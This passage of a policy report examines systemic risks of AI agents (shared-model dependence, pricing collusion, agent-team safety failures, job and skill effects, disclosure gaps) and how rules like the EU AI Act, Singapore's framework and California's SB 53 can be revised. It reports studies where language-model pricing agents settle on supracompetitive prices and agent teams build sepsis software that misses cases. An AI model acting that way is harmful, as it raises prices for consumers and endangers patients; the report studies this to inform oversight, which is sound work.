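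*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. It warns that an outage, a price rise or a decline in a model's safety could affect many products at once. But this concentration also helps evaluators, who can focus on a handful of models. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) describes a similar danger in US critical infrastructure, where it says adoption of AI is outpacing the ability to guard against its risks.

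Agents can also interfere with each other without any of them failing. In an experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between two options, and a group could finish all its jobs only if suitable numbers of agents chose each one. The researchers put either the same number or different numbers in the agents' prompts. With different numbers, choices varied enough within groups for nine of the 24 groups to finish every job. Measuring only the total number of agents who chose the first option would have missed this effect, because that total barely changed (158 of 216 with different numbers, compared with 160 with the same number).

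### Higher prices without an agreement

The best field evidence on interaction between automated systems comes from pricing software that is older than today's agents. Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations and inferred from sudden changes in a station's pricing when it had adopted the software. In markets with two competing stations, profit margins did not change when only one adopted it but rose by 28% when both did, so neither owner could have discovered the cause from one station's accounts.

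In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) study a similar case in housing, using data on American apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019. Managers with pricing software responded faster to the market, lowering rents in downturns and raising them in recoveries. But the data best fitted a model in which landlords using the same software maximised their joint profit. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that this added an average of $25 a month to the rent on 4.2 million homes, or about $1.3 billion a year in total.

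The size and cause of the increase are in dispute. Doane, Froeb and colleagues put the best published estimate for RealPage, a widely used rent-pricing program, at about 1.5%, far below the double-digit overcharges typical of cartels. That estimate is compatible with the $25 figure, since $25 is 1.5% of a rent of about $1,670. In *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) ask how much of the increase came from coordination and how much from landlords having better information.

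RealPage settled with the US Justice Department on terms that would stop landlords from using its software to track one another through confidential data (Rico, 2025, *Deal emerges from antitrust lawsuit that alleged landlords used pricing software*). RealPage paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing, and no court found that it had broken antitrust law.

Language-model agents can set high prices without sharing any confidential data. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. They instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. The agents could communicate only through their prices, yet they settled on prices above the competitive level.

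Small differences in the wording of the instructions affected prices. Prices were lower, though still above the competitive level, when the instructions mentioned that undercutting a rival usually sells more. When the instructions only stressed profit, the two firms together earned nearly as much as a monopolist. A manager could write any of these instructions without intending to fix prices. Fish and colleagues also rewound the simulation and inserted a plan to avoid price wars, after which the agents charged more.

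Differences between AI agents sometimes reduce collusion on prices. In experiments reported in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), two patient agents charged 22% above the competitive price. The excess fell to 10% when one agent cared only about immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less data about its rival's prices. It was 36% with three patient agents and 3% with five.

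A mix of models from different companies protects tenants from high rents set by landlords' agents less reliably than it protects cities from simultaneous failures. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested the cheapest models from four companies in simulated markets with four firms. When all four firms used Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit available to a monopoly. The figure was 72% for Gemini, 24% for DeepSeek and zero for GPT, whose prices drifted too high to be profitable. On average, mixed markets were no more competitive than single-model markets, although the one with all four models was.

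Changing pricing agents' incentives seems to reduce collusion more than warning them does. In the simulations in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026), a warning in the prompt reduced overpricing but did not end it. Deducting expected legal damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding another competitor had an even stronger effect. Regulators cannot yet tell how common such collusion is in real markets because, as Keppo and colleagues note, companies have only recently begun to let language models set prices.

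### Agents that share a task or a resource

Agents working together can also produce a bad result. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had either one agent or a team of nine build software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. No software could do both with the test data, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

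With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, software built by a team of agents had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than software built by a single agent. The gap was only three points when the task was to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation. Testing a model alone, or in a team on a different task, is therefore a poor guide to how safely a team will work.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete system, notice harm or try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, but explained the news results less well. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy was a written safety specification combined with one agent responsible for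 the whole system and authorised to change any part of it. The study used only Claude models, so other models may behave differently.

In the housing example, the benefits agent and the school-meals agent could each complete its task correctly without either checking whether a family has lost both kinds of support. The cities' managers would need to assign that check to someone.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares a single agent serving everyone with a team of agents, one per person, across 77 scenarios in which people had to share something. In one setting, researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result and the team achieved 30%, even though the team's agents could exchange messages.

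Larger teams tended to do worse. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. In another setting, agents shared a restaurant order or a travel booking. A special request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent had read it before ordering in only about half to two-thirds of cases.

Better rules helped, but each setting needed different rules. At a fully booked clinic, teams of Opus 5 agents found urgent patients an appointment in time, and rebooked the patients who were displaced, in 70.5% of cases. Clearer booking instructions raised that to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. A housing office whose tenants send their own agents to compete for emergency appointments could set such rules, because it runs the booking system. Paliskara and colleagues warn that nobody may be able to set them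 where agents just happen to meet.

### Jobs and skills

Employment data show possible harm to people starting their careers but little effect on workers as a whole. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the exposed occupations had held steady or grown. The comparison accounts for problems that affected a whole employer, but not for every other reason a company might stop hiring juniors.

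*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records. It found no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours and ruled out an average effect above 1%. Hiring could still have fallen, since a company that stops recruiting does not change the pay of the people it already employs.

Both studies mostly measure the effects of chatbots in the period before agents could do a day's work unaided. Estimates of agents' effects are still largely forecasts. The consultancy McKinsey has estimated that agents could automate work worth $2.9 trillion in the United States by 2030. Staufer and colleagues, who cite the figure, caution that such estimates are prone to hype and conflicts of interest.

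There is less evidence on loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find bowel growths that can become cancerous. The doctors found such growths in 28.4% of examinations before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI afterwards. The doctors may have come to rely on the AI, but the study was not a randomised trial, so changes in patients or workload could also explain the fall.

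A housing office needs reviewers who know the benefit rules well, and trainees usually learn those rules on the simple renewals that an AI agent would take over. A city might reasonably stop training caseworkers and plan to recruit experienced ones from its neighbours. If 100 cities each cut five trainee posts a year, there will be 5,000 fewer trained caseworkers after ten years, and the neighbours will have none to spare. A national count of trainees would reveal the shortage years before any city had trouble recruiting.

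### What developers disclose

Public information about agents is too patchy to measure most of these effects. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 facts about each of the 30 agents in their index, using documents and websites available at the end of 2025. They found no information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety and social impact. The gaps are largest for evidence that a product is safe.

| Public information | Agents that provide it, out of 30 |
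|---|---|
| How to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A way to report security flaws | 18 |
| Results on tests of ability | 9 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, as well as its model | 4 |
| Testing by an outside organisation | 3 |

Some developers may run tests without publishing the results. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries in the index, but only four companies provided substantive comments. The index also leaves out specialised products such as a housing agent, and even less may be public about these.

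Outsiders also have trouble counting what agents do online. Only seven of the 30 agents have published stable identifiers that let a website recognise them, while six make their traffic look like it comes from an ordinary Chrome browser. A housing office, for example, could not reliably tell how many of its applications came from tenants' AI agents.

This secrecy adds to the power of the companies that hold the information. Of the 30 agents, 21 come from companies incorporated in the United States and five from companies incorporated in China, so most other countries depend on foreign suppliers. Once 100 cities have dismissed their caseworkers, a developer could raise its prices and few of the cities could refuse to pay. According to the Roosevelt Institute's *Algorithmic Price Fixing and Housing Justice* (2026), shared technology has helped Chicago landlords consolidate their power, and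 the public can no longer see how they set rents.

### Who could monitor the whole

Several kinds of organisation could each measure part of the problem.

| Who | What they could measure | What they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sector regulators | Prices, refusals and failures across all the organisations they supervise | Effects that spread into other sectors |
| Statistical offices | Hiring, pay and training by age and occupation | Which employers use agents, unless surveys ask |
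| Incident databases | The same fault appearing in several places | Unreported incidents, and the total number of cases |
| Agent registries | Who uses which model and supplier | What happens to the people affected |
| Researchers with access to data | Causes, by comparing places with and without agents | Whatever the owners of the data withhold |

Pooling reports can reveal faults that are too rare for one deployer to recognise. If a fault affects one renewal in 200,000, each city would see it about once every four months and might treat each case as a fluke. An incident database covering all 100 cities could receive 25 reports a month. The people running it would need each city to record the model version and the type of error in the same way to recognise that the reports describe the same fault.

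A registry would make the other sources more useful. Assad and colleagues had to infer which petrol stations had adopted pricing software, and Calder-Wang and Kim collected adoption data by hand. If each city registered its agent's model, main outside services and monthly volume, a regulator could calculate how many households depended on one model, and researchers could compare cities before and after they adopted it. The detailed entries might have to stay confidential, because a public list of shared weak points would help attackers.

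Regulators are probably best placed to lead because they can require organisations to provide records, whereas a voluntary registry would tend to miss the deployers with the most to hide.

### Resilience or limits on development

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that society should become more resilient, meaning better able to withstand failures and recover from them. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks and consider alignment only one of the defences needed. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to be transformative, but think the speed at which people and organisations change will determine how fast its effects arrive.

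Others want to limit development itself, for instance through a law like Amodei's proposal to let governments block risky training. Their case is strongest for irreversible harms. Institutions may also need years to adapt to models that developers replace every few months. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can provide valuable time. But they criticise people who treat preserving the status quo as a goal in itself, and argue that many who focus on slowing AI share the industry's assumption that capability alone will transform society.

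Part of the disagreement is about evidence. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended work. In their own test, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that leading agents produced. Institutions have more time to prepare if that gap lasts, but the argument for limits becomes much stronger if it closes soon.

For the shared-model problem, resilience is worth building whichever side is right, because even a perfectly aligned model can have an outage. Regulators should also be able to test it. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that UK searches for "AI resilience" rose by 4,500% in a year, and that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience. Cities could give the term a concrete meaning by switching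 off the shared model for a day and counting the households that would have missed a payment. If the count is too high, a regulator could limit the share of households that depend on one model until the cities have a working substitute.

### How affected communities can take part

A national tenants' advice service may notice a combined effect before any city does, because it hears from people in all 100 cities and might recognise the same strange refusal letter in five of them. If one in five households affected by the fault described above asked for advice, the service would see about five cases a month, while most cities would see none.

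Tenants could take part by reporting problems to a shared database, helping to decide what a regulator counts, or sitting on the board that reviews the results. They may suggest measures that officials would overlook. An official might count wrong refusals but not how many people borrowed money while waiting for an answer.

Consultation often changes nothing. Amsterdam, for example, piloted its Smart Check model despite objections from the council representing benefit recipients. The city was free to disagree, but the objections should at least have had a defined effect on the decision.

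Tenants' participation is more likely to make a difference if it begins before a city signs a contract, while the city can still realistically reject the agent. Tenants' representatives need figures broken down by district and group, and an independent analyst to help interpret them. They also need payment for their time, or only people who can afford to volunteer will take part. Established associations may not speak for everyone, so a regulator could add tenants chosen at random, including some whom an agent has turned down.

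Representatives should also have some formal power. The regulator could agree to reopen the assessment of the shared model after ten similar reports from at least three cities, and to publish its reasons within 30 days if it decides to change nothing. The advice service would reach ten reports in about two months, while a single city that sees the fault once every four months would need more than three years.

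## Revising the rules themselves

Suppose tenants' reports lead the regulator to reassess the model that 100 cities share, and the regulator finds that every city followed the rules. The rules are then at fault, and someone with the power to change them has to do so. How long that takes depends on the kind of rule and who can object.

### Six ways to keep a rule open to revision

Legislators can attach a review clause to a rule, which requires an authority to re-examine the rule and report by a certain date, but not to change it. An expiry date is more forceful because the rule lapses unless somebody renews it. A new medicine licence in the EU, for example, lasts five years, and the company must submit updated evidence on benefits and risks to renew it. Expiry suits permissions better than protections, because a company loses some business if its permission to use an agent lapses by accident,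 but the public loses its protection if a safety rule lapses because a parliament ran out of time.

The other tools keep details out of the main law. A legislature can give a regulator delegated power to change specified parts of a law, such as a list of high-risk uses. Committees of experts can set engineering details in technical standards. Guidance explains how a broad existing duty, such as acting for good customer outcomes, applies to a new product. A voluntary framework with version numbers has no legal force, so its publisher can rewrite it at any time.

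| Tool | Usual speed | Who can contest a change |
|---|---|---|
| Review clause | One to five years between reviews, plus the time to pass a law | Anyone may comment; legislators decide |
| Expiry date | Fixed in advance | Whoever must approve the renewal |
| Delegated power | Several months to a year or more | In the EU, Parliament or the Council can block the change; courts can annul it |
| Technical standard | Several years | Members of the standards body; in the EU, governments and Parliament can also object |
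| Guidance under a broad duty | Days to months | Anyone affected can argue in court that the duty means something else |
| Voluntary framework | Weeks to months | Anyone may comment, but nobody can block a change |

The quickest tools also tend to be the least binding. Tenants can comment on most changes, but they have little chance of stopping one except through a legislature or a court, and both are slow.

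### How planned reviews have worked in older fields

Planned reviews are often late, even when a law sets the date. The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits on common air pollutants every five years. The agency issued its first limits in 1971 and made later decisions on ozone in 1979, 1993, 1997, 2008, 2015 and 2020. Only two of the five intervals between those decisions were close to five years. Three of the six decisions tightened the limit, one loosened it and two left it unchanged.

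Revising the limit for lead took much longer. The EPA set a limit in 1978 and did not change it until 2008, after campaigners sued and a court ordered the agency to complete its review. The new limit was ten times stricter. A review date is therefore much more useful if somebody outside the agency can enforce it.

In drug licensing, confirming evidence often arrives late. The US Food and Drug Administration can approve a drug for a serious disease on early signs of benefit if the company then runs a trial to confirm them. In 2022, the US health department's inspector general reported that 104 of 278 such approvals still had incomplete trials, and that 35 of those 104 had at least one trial past its planned completion date. The agency approved Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth, in 2011. A confirmatory trial reported no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023.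 Congress has since allowed the agency to require that the trial be under way before it approves the drug. A regulator of AI agents could similarly require a working monitoring system before it grants agents wider permissions.

Reviews can also change nothing. In *Reexamining Regulations* (2007), the US Government Accountability Office studied nine agencies that had completed more than 1,300 reviews in six years. Reviews required by law most often led to no change, while reviews that agencies started themselves more often led to further action. Agencies probably choose to review rules they already suspect are failing, so this difference doesn't mean that compulsory reviews are useless.

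Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener, in *Adaptive Regulation* (2019), distinguish discretionary adaptation, in which a regulator decides what to do after each review, from automatic adaptation, in which the rule changes by a formula fixed in advance. An automatic rule for the housing agent might double the random sample of approvals whenever auditors find two serious errors in a month. Such a rule avoids the delays of the EPA's reviews but works only for problems that people already know how to measure. Bennear and Wiener add that frequent revision is not always worthwhile, because gathering evidence takes effort and unstable rules are disruptive.

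This record is only modest evidence for planned review, because McCray and colleagues found few programmes that practised it, and counts of reviews and changes cannot show whether people ended up safer.

### Singapore's version numbers

Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) launched version 1.0 of the framework for agents on 22 January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) calls the framework a "living document" and invites comments through an online form. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies.

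Version 1.5 of IMDA's framework added system complexity and third-party supply to the risk factors, and covered risks from several agents working together. It also added advice on managing changes and on monitoring how often people override an agent. A city that based its controls on version 1.0 would have missed that advice, so it should check for new versions at least as often as it reviews its own controls. IMDA updated the document again on 5 June but kept the number 1.5, so a contract that refers to the framework should give the date as well as the version.

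Few legislatures could have added so much in four months. IMDA could because the framework is voluntary, so organisations can ignore additions they dislike. The process also relied heavily on companies, which know what is workable but have less reason to suggest expensive protections for other people. IMDA's list of changes does not link each one to the feedback behind it, so an outsider cannot tell which suggestions it rejected.

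### The EU's yearly review

*Article 112* of the EU AI Act sets several timetables for reviewing the Act. The European Commission must assess the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses every year. By August 2028, and every four years after that, it must consider whether the high-risk list needs new areas. It must also report on the Act as a whole by August 2029.

The Act's risk classes do not change when an agent's volume grows a hundredfold, a problem the 2029 report would probably cover. If the housing agent's developer released a model every three months, the agent could go through about ten models before then. The Commission may propose an amendment sooner, but no deadline requires it to.

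The first yearly review, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), appeared on 20 May 2026, almost ten months after the Act's first year ended. Most of its evidence dates from mid-2025 or earlier. The Commission's staff sorted 3,791 incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025 and examined about 30% of them more closely. They also consulted national governments, which generally thought it too early to change either list. The bans had applied only since February 2025 and authorities could not yet enforce them, while the high-risk rules did not yet apply. None of the concerns the Commission flagged for monitoring was specific to agents.

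A public consultation drew 547 responses. Just over 10% of respondents proposed new bans, and about 20% wanted additions to the high-risk list. The Commission counted everyone who skipped these questions as satisfied with the lists, which may overstate support for them.

The review identified a potential gap in the Act, which did not ban AI that generates child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. But EU governments had confirmed a compromise text covering prohibited practices on 13 May, a week before the review was published, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. The review therefore came too late to prompt the ban.

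It may have had more effect on housing. Several respondents objected that the high-risk list did not explicitly mention software that manages access to social housing. The European Commission noted many such points for its guidelines, and the draft guidelines name social housing. The incident data also included algorithms that flagged housing benefit recipients for fraud and led to unnecessary investigations.

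The European Commission can add a high-risk use to the EU AI Act through a delegated act if the use falls within one of the Act's eight areas and is at least as dangerous as those already listed. To remove a use, it must show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that overall protection would not fall. Parliament and the Council each have three months to object to either kind of change, and either can extend that period by three months. A new ban requires a full amendment to the Act.

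### The EU's changed timetable

The EU's other revision in 2026 was much faster. The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus in November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply. Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as recorded in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

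The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attributes the delay not only to the missing standards but also to governments' slowness in setting up the national authorities that supervise compliance. The Commission had proposed that the rules for systems such as the housing agent start six months after it confirmed that enough standards and other support were available, or on 2 December 2027 at the latest. Legislators kept only the final date. A fixed date is easier to plan for, but the rules will not apply until December 2027 even if the standards are ready a year earlier.

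The law loosened some duties permanently. Organisations once had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, and now they have to take measures to support its development. The Commission also lost its power to impose a template for monitoring plans and will publish a voluntary one instead.

Other changes made the Act stricter or more useful for protecting people. Besides adding the new ban, the European Union gave the Commission's AI Office detailed powers to inspect and fine the companies it supervises. Deployers may now process sensitive data to detect bias where strictly necessary. Under the original Act, only providers of high-risk systems could do this. The housing office can therefore run some of its own checks on how the agent treats tenants with disabilities, under the same safeguards.

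### California's yearly recommendations

California's SB 53 sets thresholds of 10²⁶ training operations and $500 million in annual revenue, which could become outdated. If training became three times as efficient each year, a developer could match a model at today's threshold with about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two, and the law would not cover either model.

California's Department of Technology must assess every year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", according to *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The state's emergency services office must also start publishing anonymized yearly summaries of critical safety incidents, which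 could supply some of the evidence for the assessments.

The department can only recommend changes. Only the Legislature can adopt them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. An earlier draft of the law would have let the state's attorney general adjust the definition of a developer by regulation, but legislators removed that provision, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, a year after the first recommendations.

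This arrangement leaves a major decision to elected representatives and lets companies and campaigners contest it in public. But the Legislature doesn't have to respond, so good recommendations could go unused, as happened with the US highway safety agency's studies of its own rules. California has meanwhile shown some interest in going further. On 18 November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight. The first yearly recommendations were not yet due, so the planned review can hardly have caused this announcement.

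### The UK's existing duties

UK regulators have mostly kept existing legal duties and explained how those duties apply to agents. Four of them coordinate this work through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The forum asked developers, deployers, academics and civil society for their views in DRCF's *Call for Views* (2025). DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), released in March, drew on the replies, though the forum said the paper did not indicate policy. The joint statement on how existing law applies to personal agents followed in October.

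Guidance can change even faster. The FCA published its expectations for financial agents on a web page on 23 November and modified the page the next day. It plans regular updates, according to Albu. Firms that rely on such a page should keep dated copies to show what the regulator expected when they launched their products.

This approach depends on regulators finding out about products in time. On 16 November, the four regulators wrote to the Chancellor, two secretaries of state and the minister for AI about personal agents (DRCF, 2026). They said that some companies had engaged early, but that engagement "has not been consistently early or open", in a passage Loosemore quotes. Existing duties apply whether or not a company talks to its regulator first, but a regulator that learns about an agent only at its launch has to write guidance while people are already using it.

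Existing duties may also be inadequate. PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026) reports that the FCA was calling for tougher AI rules in July, as banks began to offer agents. Ministers have also asked 19 regulators to publish AI plans and report on their progress every year, according to DSIT and DBT's *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*. Those reports could become a regular review, but the request is about supporting safe innovation, so a regulator could report good progress without counting how many people an agent had harmed.

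### Objections to revisable rules

Businesses complain that they cannot plan around rules that keep changing. The EU's delay of its August 2026 deadline supports this complaint, since suppliers that had already prepared spent money that slower competitors could put off spending. But that change was not part of the Act's review timetable. To make changes easier to plan for, legislators can publish review dates and give businesses enough time to prepare before a change takes effect. They can also exempt existing systems, as the EU does until a system's design changes significantly, though people affected by those systems then go without the new protection.

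Capture by the best-informed companies is harder to prevent. The EU consultation received responses from 150 companies and 93 associations, but only 56 civil society groups and five consumer organisations. A regulator can pay for independent analysis, publish who asked for each change, and require companies to supply information instead of inviting them to. It can also reserve positions for other interests. According to Uuk, the EU Act's Advisory Forum elected two co-chairs in November, one to represent commercial views and one to represent non-commercial views. Its members also discussed agents as a possible subject for their advice.

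Frequent revision costs small organisations more in proportion to their size. If a framework changes three times a year and each version takes 20 hours to read and apply, the work costs €2,400 a year at €40 an hour. That is trivial for a city but significant for a charity with two employees. Regulators can group minor changes into one yearly revision and publish a short list of what is new. The AI Omnibus also lets all small and medium-sized companies use a simpler quality management system, which the Act had reserved for the very smallest. Such relief should cover only paperwork, since a supplier with five employees can sell an agent that decides 50,000 renewals a month.

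The EPA has tightened its ozone limit more often than it has loosened it, which is evidence against some critics' expectation that revision will only loosen rules. These critics reason that companies lobby constantly while affected people rarely have the time. The EPA had advantages many AI regulators lack, including decades of health research, an independent scientific committee and campaigners able to sue. Legislators can provide some protection by keeping the stricter rule in force until a review is complete, so that nobody gains by delaying the review.

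### Telling learning from weakening

Four tests help to distinguish a rule that has improved through experience from one that has given way to pressure.

- **Did somebody record the trigger beforehand?** Otherwise, almost any inconvenient result can become a reason to change the rule.
- **Is the evidence public?** Outsiders need to be able to check whether it supports the change.
- **Could the same process have tightened the rule?** If no possible finding would have led to a stricter rule, the review was only a way to loosen it.
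- **Did anyone independent review the change?** The reviewer should not be the organisation that benefits.

The table applies these tests to the four cases, with the EU's two revisions listed separately.

| Revision | Trigger recorded beforehand | Public evidence | Ready to tighten | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's version 1.5 | No, only a promise of updates | Partly: case studies and a list of changes | Yes: mostly added advice | Partly: companies commented |
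| EU yearly review | Yes: a yearly date and legal criteria | Yes, but much of it a year old | Yes: it identified a missing ban | Partly: the Commission reports to Parliament and the Council |
| EU change of timetable | No | Partly: stated reasons, mainly late standards | Mixed: later duties, but a new ban and stronger enforcement | Yes: legislators decided, after opinions from data protection authorities and others |
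| California's definitions | Yes: a yearly date | Too early to tell | Possible, but untested | Yes: a department advises and the Legislature decides |
| UK guidance on agents | No | Partly: a call for views and published statements | Some signs: the FCA has sought tougher rules | Limited: mainly courts, if somebody sues |

The EU's yearly review does well on these tests but has not yet visibly changed either list. Singapore's revision does worse but produced useful advice within four months. A loose process matters less for a voluntary document, because nobody loses a legal protection if the publisher makes a mistake.

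The EU changed its timetable mainly because of poor preparation. Late standards were a legitimate reason to postpone the rules, but they gave no evidence about whether the rules protect people, because the rules had not yet applied. Legislators could have passed the first test by specifying in the original Act what would happen if the standards were late.

A council can also use these tests. In the worst case, the housing agent's new model could make six or seven wrong decisions a month, slightly over the limit of five. If the housing office asks the council to raise the limit to eight only because the new model might exceed the current one, agreeing would weaken the rule to fit the result.

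The request would be more convincing if the council had decided at launch to compare the limit with caseworkers' error rate after a year, and to lower it to three if any model stayed at or below three for twelve months. Suppose the outside auditor then spends about 200 hours checking 2,000 decisions that caseworkers made without the agent, and finds ten wrong ones. At that rate, caseworkers would make about 250 wrong decisions in 50,000 cases. The council could reasonably raise the limit to eight, provided it published the auditor's figures and let tenants' representatives question them before the vote.
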